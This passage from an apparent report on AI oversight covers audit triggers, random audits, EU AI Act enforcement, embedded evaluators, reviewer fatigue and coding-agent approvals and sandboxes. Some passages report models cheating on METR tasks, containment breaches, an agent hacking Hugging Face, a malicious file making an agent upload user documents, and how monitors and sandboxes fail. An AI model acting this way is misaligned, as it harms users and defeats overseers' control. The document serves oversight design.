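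These are good objections to fees and to a witness rule with no exceptions. They are weaker against a witness rule in fields where AI can help people produce the witness. An amateur with a capable model can now write a reproducer that once required an expert. The bigger obstacle is then lack of access to the evidence, which an office can address.

The office could keep a separate channel for *leads*, suspicions that nobody has to answer individually. It would record each one and investigate a random sample. Suppose it investigates 30 a week, which takes 30 hours. After ten weeks, it would expect to have found 0.3 errors if the leads were no better than chance, and 9 if 3% of them were right. If the rate were 3%, the office should start investigating every lead, because an hour's review is worthwhile at a rate of only 1%. It should also look for clusters, because ten uneasy people who name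 the same model deserve more attention than ten who name different ones. If an objector flooded this channel too, the office could keep its sample the same size, but it should sample by person as well as by lead so that one prolific sender doesn't crowd out the rest.

If reviewers have no duty to answer the leads sent through a channel, they may ignore them. Publishing the results of the random sample would make that harder to hide. Someone with the power to stop a release should read every lead that warns of severe, irreversible harm, not just a sample, because missing one could be disastrous.

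Another reply is to help people state their claims. British public authorities must by law advise people who ask them for information. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the regulator (ICO), confirms that a request is not invalid merely because AI wrote it or because it misstates the law. If a request is too broad, the authority must help the person narrow it. The authority may still refuse requests that are excessively burdensome or intended only to disrupt, so requests are screened for their effect on the office rather than for how well they are written.

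An AI oversight body could use a model for much of this work, such as collecting details of what the person saw, which output the worry concerns and what would show whether it was justified. The body should be careful about letting the model write the challenge, since the person may not notice if the model reports an additional fault that doesn't exist.

The most useful approach is probably to let people complain that an output can't be checked. The challenger would only have to point to an important claim that has no support, without showing that the answer is wrong. Marro and colleagues' obscurity claims work this way, and so do NRC contentions that something is missing from an application. People affected by the Idaho tool could have made such a complaint on the first day, because their cuts came with no explanation. The state would then have had to explain the cuts or reverse them.

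People could object to anything by saying its explanation is incomplete, because every explanation leaves something out. So a challenger should have to name what is missing and say how it could change the decision. The office should also decide in advance how much explanation each kind of work needs. An advertisement may need none, but a decision to cut somebody's care should come with the inputs, the rule used to calculate the budget from them, and enough detail for the person to redo the calculation.

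## Setting the triggers for a deep audit

Not every challenge that deserves an answer deserves a full investigation. A *deep audit* is a slow, expensive examination of an item or a whole system. A routine check might run a program's tests, whereas in a deep audit an expert might redo the analysis, trace every source and read the agent's logs. A *trigger* is the condition that starts a deep audit.

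### When a deep audit pays for itself

The test for whether a challenge is worth making also applies to a deep audit. With $p$ and $d$ again standing for the chance that the item is faulty and the chance of finding the fault, $L$ for the loss prevented and $k$ for the cost of the audit, the audit is worth opening when

$$p \times d \times L > k, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{k}{d\,L}$$

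Suppose that a deep audit in the review office takes two hours and costs \$200, that it finds 90% of faults, and that finding one prevents a loss of \$10,000. Auditing a faulty item then prevents an average loss of \$9,000, so the trigger is a fault probability of 200/9,000, or 2.2%. Flagged items are faulty 8.3% of the time, so auditing one prevents \$750 of losses on average, well above the \$200 cost. Unflagged items have a 0.11% chance of a fault, so auditing one prevents only about \$10.

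$L$ can be much smaller than the harm the fault could do, because an audit prevents very little if it finishes after the damage is done or if nobody has to act on its findings. The office should include the author's time and the harm from the delay in $k$, or it will open too many audits.

The formula assumes that the office would release any item it didn't audit. If the office would instead hold flagged items, as it should under the blocking threshold, an audit is useful mainly because it lets the office release sound work. The audit is then worth about \$375 per flagged item, which is still more than it costs.

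### Why the average yield is misleading

The more suspicious version of the office's first check, which flags 18% of sound items, adds 797 flags a week, of which only 5 (0.6%) are faulty. Auditing them all would cost \$159,400 and prevent about \$45,000 of losses. Hiring more auditors wouldn't help, because each of these audits costs more than it is worth. (Limited audit capacity is a separate problem.)

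A manager looking at the average would miss this. Of all 1,877 items the suspicious check flags, 5.1% are faulty, more than twice the trigger. The average stays high because it includes the 90 errors the office was already catching. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, the check could flag 44% of all sound work before the average fell to 2.2%. At that point, an item that barely met the threshold for a flag would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being faulty.

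If the check gives each item a score, the office can choose any score as the trigger for an audit. The net benefit in the table is the loss prevented minus the cost of the audits.

| Items audited | Audits a week | Errors found | Audits that find an error | Chance of a fault in the least suspicious item audited | Net weekly benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those more likely faulty than not | 41 | 27 | 67% | 50% | \$266,000 |
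| Those above 2.2% | 628 | 75 | 12% | 2.2% | \$624,000 |
| All that the first check flags | 1,080 | 81 | 7.5% | 1% | \$594,000 |
| All that the suspicious check flags | 1,877 | 86 | 4.6% | 0.4% | \$480,000 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | almost 0 | −\$1,100,000 |

The best threshold for a deep audit excludes about 450 of the 1,080 items the first check flags, because those 450 contain only about 7 errors. If an office's check gives a flag but no score, the office can't identify those 450, so it should audit all 1,080.

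An office can test whether its last flags are worth auditing by auditing a random sample of them. It doesn't need to know $d$, because $p \times d$ is the share of audits that find an error, and it can compare that share with $k/L$, which is 2% here. Auditing 200 of the 797 extra flags would cost \$40,000. The office would expect to find 4 errors if auditing these flags only broke even, but at the rates in this example it would expect to find about 1. The test is rough, but it costs much less than spending \$159,400 every week to audit them all.

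The extra flags may still warrant a lighter check than a deep audit. A twelve-minute check that costs \$20 and catches half of all faults has a trigger of 0.4%, and the extra flags exceed it.

### Events, changes and complaints

A score isn't the only possible trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score | An item's chance of a fault is above 2.2% | Ranks every item | Overlooks faults unlike past ones |
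| Specific event | An agent exceeds its permissions | Direct evidence of a problem | Often comes after some harm |
| Change in the system | The office's supplier replaces its model | Comes before any harm | Most changes are harmless |
| Credible complaint | A user sends in a failing test | Draws on what outsiders see | Misses people who don't know how to complain |
| Random draw | 45 unflagged items a week | Covers everything | Finds few faults directly |

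The office's figures can go out of date when the system changes, such as when a new model starts producing some of the work. If the first check catches the new model's faults as well as it caught the old model's, unflagged items become worth a deep audit only when 17% of the new work is faulty. But if the check flags the new faults no more often than sound work, a fault rate of 2.2% is enough. After a change, the office should first test whether the check still works, which may take only a few dozen planted faults.

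A person's record of past complaints can be enough to trigger a deep audit. If one in twenty of their complaints has been right, the next one has about a 5% chance of being right, which justifies a deep audit even without a witness.

### Why some audits should be random

If the office audits only flagged items, as the formula alone implies it should, it will never learn what its score misses. A score is usually built from faults that somebody has already found, so the office's records can look excellent while it releases items with a new kind of fault.

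Auditing 45 unflagged items a week, or 0.5% of them, costs \$9,000. At the usual miss rate, the office would find two or three errors this way in a year. If the number of missed errors tripled, it would find about seven. Random audits would therefore be slow to reveal such an increase, but they may be the only way to detect it.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates the difficulty with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 contains only 2 defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The usual remedy is to sample some groups more heavily and adjust the estimates afterwards. If 500 of the office's unflagged items came from a new model, a simple random sample of 45 would include only two or three of them. The office could instead sample 20 of the 500 and 25 of the other 8,420. Its estimates would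 then count each audited item from the new model as 25 items and each other audited item as about 337.

Random audits also discourage people from staying just below a known audit threshold. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers an investor who can learn a borrower's true income only by paying to check it. If the investor must either always check a given claim or never check it, the best contract is a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor checks only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. This rule can be public because a borrower can avoid a check only by paying in full, so nobody gains by avoiding one. In the review office, however, items below the threshold go out unchecked, so an author who knows the threshold may try to get under it without fixing the fault.

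Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random audits generally do better than guaranteed ones, because an audit only has to be likely enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose skipping a test saves an author \$18, audits detect this 90% of the time, and getting caught costs the author \$4,000 in lost work. Skipping the test stops being profitable once the chance of an audit exceeds 0.5%, the chance that the 45 random audits provide. If getting caught cost only \$400, the office would need about 446 random audits a week, at a cost of \$89,000.

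### How the US tax authority chooses returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1% of individual tax returns. It selects many of them using a secret scoring formula based on audits of randomly chosen returns. The random audits can also reveal misreporting that the score alone would miss, which helps the IRS decide where to look. Relying heavily on such audits, the IRS estimated that in 2014–2016 people misreported about 1% of their wages but 55% of the income that nobody else reports to the agency.

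Random audits are unpopular because most of the people they burden have done nothing wrong. In 1995 the IRS canceled a plan to audit about 150,000 randomly chosen returns after objections to the cost and the burden on taxpayers. Its previous random audits had covered returns for 1988, and the next ones began with returns for 2001, so the formula depended on old data for over a decade. The new program covered more than 40,000 returns for 2001 and about 13,000 a year from 2006, and it limited what auditors asked by using information the IRS already held. Random audits of AI work should be easier to defend, since they take some of authors' time but don't search anyone's private finances.

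*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023), by Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and Stuart, found that a dollar spent on audits initially raised \$2.17 on average. Audits fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, and the economists used this drop to estimate that the audits that were cut had returned more per dollar than the average audit. An agency therefore has to measure the return on its last audits, since it can be above or below the average. Using random audits, the economists also found that people paid more tax in the years after an audit, and that this extra revenue was at least three times what the audit itself had raised. Nobody has measured whether AI developers respond in a similar way, but if they do, the office's formula undervalues audits.

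The choice of what the score measures also matters. Elzayn and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though the IRS doesn't collect data on race. Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations, choosing these audits to minimize the share that found nothing tended to raise audit rates for Black taxpayers, while choosing them to find the most unpaid tax did not. An office that judges its auditors by how often they find something encourages them to look for small, obvious faults. The formula avoids this by multiplying the chance of a fault by the loss.

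### Early-warning tests for whole models

AI developers use a similar arrangement for whole models, which can take experts weeks to evaluate fully. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, quick automated tests indicate whether a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If the tests suggest it has, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A group of OpenAI leaders then recommends safeguards, and the company's top management can accept or reject the recommendation.

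Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous so that a model shouldn't reach that level between rounds of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was not yet at the dangerous level but that a version released within months might be, and brought forward its protective measures. The alert worked as intended even though the model turned out to be below the dangerous level, because an early-warning test should produce many more false alarms than misses when a false alarm leads only to a fuller evaluation.

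If models become so good at such a test that every new one trips it, the test no longer helps anyone decide which models need a full evaluation. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR had to rely partly on general trends and information from Anthropic.

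Sometimes the score itself is unclear. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated. The estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 if they counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. If the trigger for a full evaluation had been 40 hours, for example, the decision to run one would have depended on how METR counted the cheating. When a cheap test gives a result this ambiguous, the developer should treat the trigger as met.

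### Alerts and evaluations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a way to prompt an investigation. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Act's scientific panel can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission, and an alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 votes if every seat is filled. The alert must also state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The AI Office can then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

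Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether it is following the rules, or when the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. An alert can prompt an evaluation but isn't required. The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

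The AI Office has so far relied largely on letters. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. After a special meeting in October, the scientific panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. The Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, mentions these requests and the Office's first enforcement actions, but no qualified alert or evaluation under Article 92.

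Starting with letters makes sense for a small staff. A letter takes far less work than an evaluation, so a much weaker suspicion justifies sending one. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI discovered some of its own incidents months late. Incomplete answers are also a good reason to evaluate the models.

### One-off audits and standing access

When the stakes are large enough, the trigger for a deep audit is so low that it is always met. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, describes a September warning by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might seize much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage would be \$200 billion and a \$5 million evaluation has an even chance of preventing it. The evaluation is then worthwhile if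 the probability of such a fault is above 1 in 20,000. Amodei's figure is speculative, but even if the damage were a hundred times smaller, the trigger would be only 0.5%. No early-warning test can currently rule out a risk that small, so it may be better to have evaluators inside the company all the time.

Another argument for standing access is that some faults cause harm long before release. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. In the formula, $d$ for such a test was zero. Access also affected $d$ in an experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a model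 with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The sample is tiny, but the result is what one would expect.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to six METR employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

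OpenAI followed in November with what it calls embedded assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. These projects have more access than most earlier outside testing, but their subjects are fixed, and Apollo's and Transluce's also have fixed end dates. They therefore fall between a one-off audit and standing access.

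| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR on Anthropic's August risk report, October | Only the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories |
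| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November | Agreed models, data and records, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

Critics say OpenAI's version falls well short of the "employee-like access" that its CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Von Arx's complaint is serious because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. An evaluator limited to an agreed list of subjects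 will probably miss a problem that nobody thought to list.

Giving evaluators better access can also leave the public with less evidence to check. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how they depended on redacted material. Outsiders have to take much of such an assessment on trust, but that is probably better than being able to see all the evidence when that evidence is much less conclusive.

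Embedded evaluators also have less power than the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar quoted in 凤凰网's summary, notes that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity and in extreme cases close it, while embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company ignored half of the serious findings, $L$ in the formula would be halved and the trigger would double. Publication puts some pressure on the company, and a regulator with the EU's powers could add more. Hill concedes that resident examiners have missed major bank failures, that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks, and that constant supervision is expensive. Small developers may not be able to afford it. One-off audits by people with no ongoing ties to the company are therefore still a useful check on the embedded evaluators.

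### Signs that a trigger is set too low or too high

When a trigger is too low, the number of audits rises much faster than the number of errors they find, as would happen if the office audited the extra flags from the suspicious check. But a low yield doesn't prove that the audits are wasteful, because an audit is worth running if its chance of finding an error exceeds $k/L$, its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If an evaluation costs \$5 million and would prevent \$2 billion of damage whenever it found a fault, it is worth running even if 99 out of 100 such evaluations find nothing.

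Setting the trigger too high can make an office's audit record look impressive. An office that audited only items that were more likely than not to be faulty would find an error in two-thirds of its audits, but it would miss 73 of the 100 errors and lose more than half of the possible benefit. Evidence that the trigger was too high would appear in customer complaints, accidents and the results of random audits, not in the records of these audits.

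The office should record how each serious fault was found and what score the item had received. If many of the faulty items scored just below the threshold for a deep audit, the office should lower the threshold. If they scored the same as ordinary sound work, lowering the threshold enough to catch them would mean auditing thousands of sound items, so the office needs a better way to score items.

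A trigger may never have fired because it doesn't work or because there was nothing to find. The office can test it by planting a fault serious enough that it should set the trigger off.

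## Matching escalations to what reviewers can handle

An audit can be worth doing and still not happen because nobody has time for it. Suppose the review office employs ten auditors, who together can do 200 deep audits a week. The first check sends them 1,080 flags. If they pick 200 at random, about 17 of those will be faulty, and the auditors will find 15 of the errors.

The office then switches to the more suspicious version of the check, and the pile grows to 1,877 items, 95 of them faulty. Auditing 200 of them at random now covers about 10 faulty items and finds 9 errors, 40% fewer than before, even though the check itself catches more.

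That matters most if the office releases the flagged items it has no time to audit. If it holds them instead, the suspicious check stops five or six more errors a week, worth less than \$60,000, but it also holds back about 785 more sound items, which costs about \$390,000.

### Putting the flags in order

The auditors find fewer errors because they choose at random. If the check gives each item a score and they start with the highest, the extra flags end up at the bottom of the pile, where nobody reaches them. Both versions of the check then lead to the same 200 audits. (The last column assumes the bell curves of signal detection theory.)

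| Check | Flags a week | Errors found, random order | Errors found, highest scores first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check | 1,080 | 15 | 58 |
| More suspicious check | 1,877 | 9 | 58 |

Ranking helps only if faulty items tend to score higher than sound ones. In the restaurant experiment, Qwen3-next's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so sorting its verdicts by confidence would put them in nearly random order. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports a similar problem with systems that approve coding agents' commands. It pairs dangerous tasks with "safe twins", in which the corresponding command is harmless. One system, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe ones. It may do better on ordinary commands, but its verdicts on these pairs don't help reviewers decide what to look at first.

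Better evidence can fix this. The paper's system, CAPER, looks at what a command does as well as its text, and it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the safe ones. In one task, the agent ran check-deps.py, a script that came with the project. The script tried to send out the contents of a private settings file, and nothing in the command's text showed this.

An office that can't rank its flags may do better with shorter reviews. The twelve-minute check from the previous section catches half of all faults. Applying it to all 1,080 flags takes 216 hours and finds 45 errors, three times as many as 200 random deep audits find in 400 hours. Applying it to the suspicious check's 1,877 flags takes 375 hours and finds 47 or 48. More flags can therefore help slightly while there is time to review them, but the gain would disappear if the extra work lowered the share of faults reviewers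 catch from 50% to 47%.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets worse with every item beyond a certain number. A coding agent proposes 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. Fixed rules and an AI model give each action a risk score, and those above a threshold go to the reviewer. Turan chose hard cases and labeled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The last two groups count as dangerous.

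If $\ell$ is the number of items the reviewer has handled and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ items. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each item, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of $C = 25$, for example, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th item.

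A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one tires the reviewer. Turan tried every threshold and found the one that let the least danger through.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if all 125 are escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
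| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The finding that escalating everything is worse follows from that assumption, as Turan says, and testing it would require a study of real reviewers. The best rates also don't apply to other settings. The best policy escalates about two-thirds of these actions, probably because two-thirds of them are dangerous. In an office where 1% of items are faulty, the best share would almost certainly be much lower.

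The result also depends on the reviewer reviewing actions in the order they arrive. If the reviewer took the riskiest first, extra escalations would join the end of the queue and couldn't affect anything ahead of them. Under Turan's formula, escalating more would then never let more danger through. But an office often can't sort these requests by risk, because an agent that has stopped to ask permission is waiting for an answer.

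Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement on the 125 actions was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers may agree more or less. Still, an office should decide what it wants escalated before it blames fatigue for inconsistent decisions.

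### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly, and doctors can override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who checked the overrides judged from 29% to 100% of them appropriate.

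Even warnings about very severe drug interactions are often unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 such warnings at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of the warnings.

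Inappropriate overrides can still harm patients. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of 2,448 overrides, 18% of which reviewers judged inappropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

It is harder to show that the number of alerts causes bad decisions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 clinicians who received more than a million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance was also lower when reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the following months. The number of reminders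 per visit and their repetition therefore seem to matter more than the total amount of work. Another possible explanation for the lower acceptance is that clinicians who get more reminders get less useful ones. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

Cutting alerts can save a lot of time without obvious harm. The Children's Hospital Association (2026) describes a hospital whose alerts about deteriorating patients often came after staff had already noticed. The hospital cut its total alerts by more than half, and the time staff spent on them fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. It found no evidence that staff were slower to call for help, though a single hospital could easily miss a rare delay.

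Some interruptions are worth keeping. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, an alert for patients with bacterial sinusitis raised the share who got the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Clinicians typically took seven seconds to respond. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians were much more responsive to alerts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't, and argues against switching the interruptions off. Both alerts asked for something specific that the clinician could do immediately.

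### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

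Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suspected that people were pressing the "nothing there" key out of habit. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments with more realistic luggage images, it persisted even when people could make corrections. The effect also appears in trained professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) put the same set of mammograms into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and into a test session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the test.

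Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that most of the effect came from people needing stronger evidence before reporting a target, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets changed little. A suspicious first check can therefore make the human reviewers who follow it more trusting, because it lowers the proportion of flagged items that are faulty. In the office, that proportion falls from 8.3% to 5.1%. Ranking raises it to about 32% among the 200 highest-scoring items.

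Rare errors also make it expensive to pay people to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose an auditor who checks an item properly catches 90% of faults but would need \$20 to make the extra effort worthwhile. The office pays a bonus whenever an item turns out to be correct. Careful work affects the bonus only if the item was faulty, so with a fault probability of $p$ the bonus $B$ has to satisfy

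$$0.9\,p\,B \ge 20$$

In the flagged pile, where 8.3% of items are faulty, the bonus must be at least \$267 an item. The minimum rises to \$2,222 if 1% of items are faulty, and to \$22,222 if 0.1% are. The office would pay the bonus on almost every item, because almost every item is correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

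According to Knowledge at Wharton, organizations may respond to reviewers' disengagement by delaying better AI, doing without human checks, or preferring a less reliable model that keeps people engaged. Disengagement is less of a problem if the AI's mistakes are predictable, because people then know where to concentrate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI looked confident. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, which works only if the AI's confidence is informative.

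### How people approve the actions of coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission so often that approving can become a reflex. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* put users' approval rate for permission prompts at about 93% in May 2026, slightly below the company's August figure of 97%. In its experiment with paid testers, vigilance dropped after 50 prompts, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The AI overseer blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session was.

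The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they show that people read what the agent proposes when it is worth reading.

Many users who get too many prompts turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of these rules let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, someone who approves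 "python3 setup.py" approves whatever is in that script.

Care in one kind of review doesn't guarantee care in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more problems and face more prompts, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

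### Reducing the number of decisions

The most effective remedy is usually to stop asking people to approve actions that can't do much harm. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic found that adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Of 10,000 typical actions by its internal coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An AI reviewer judged the other 720, which would otherwise have gone to people, and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and a human had to step in for the other three.

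A sandbox protects only against the threats its designers anticipated. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Isolation also hid the agent from customers' security software. A reviewer who sees only the actions that leave the sandbox can't notice a problem developing inside it.

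An *escalation budget* limits the number of items a check may send to people. The office could set a limit of 200 a week, which would force whoever runs the check to decide which flags matter most. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) similarly advises hospitals to limit drug interaction alerts to severe risks and track how often doctors override them. But a fixed budget would stay the same even if a new model doubled the number of faulty items and the office needed more audits, so severe risks should be exempt from the limit.

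Budgets can also protect old alerts from scrutiny. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that hospital staff were reluctant to add alerts but rarely changed or retired existing ones. The administration considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, whether or not doctors found it helpful or patients did better. An office with a budget should periodically reconsider whether to keep each kind of flag, based on the errors it has helped people find.

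*Batching* means reviewing items together instead of one at a time, which lets reviewers rank them and spares reviewers constant interruptions. One form is approving an agent's plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give people much more information than the single-line commands typical of permission prompts. But an agent can depart from a plan after someone approves it. Batching finished work is also risky if a fault does damage before anyone reviews the batch.

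### Keeping reviewers alert

Rotating reviewers gives them a rest before their attention fades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Rotation suits short, self-contained items best. Someone who takes over supervising a long coding project has to learn what the agent has been doing and may miss a problem that the previous reviewer would have recognized.

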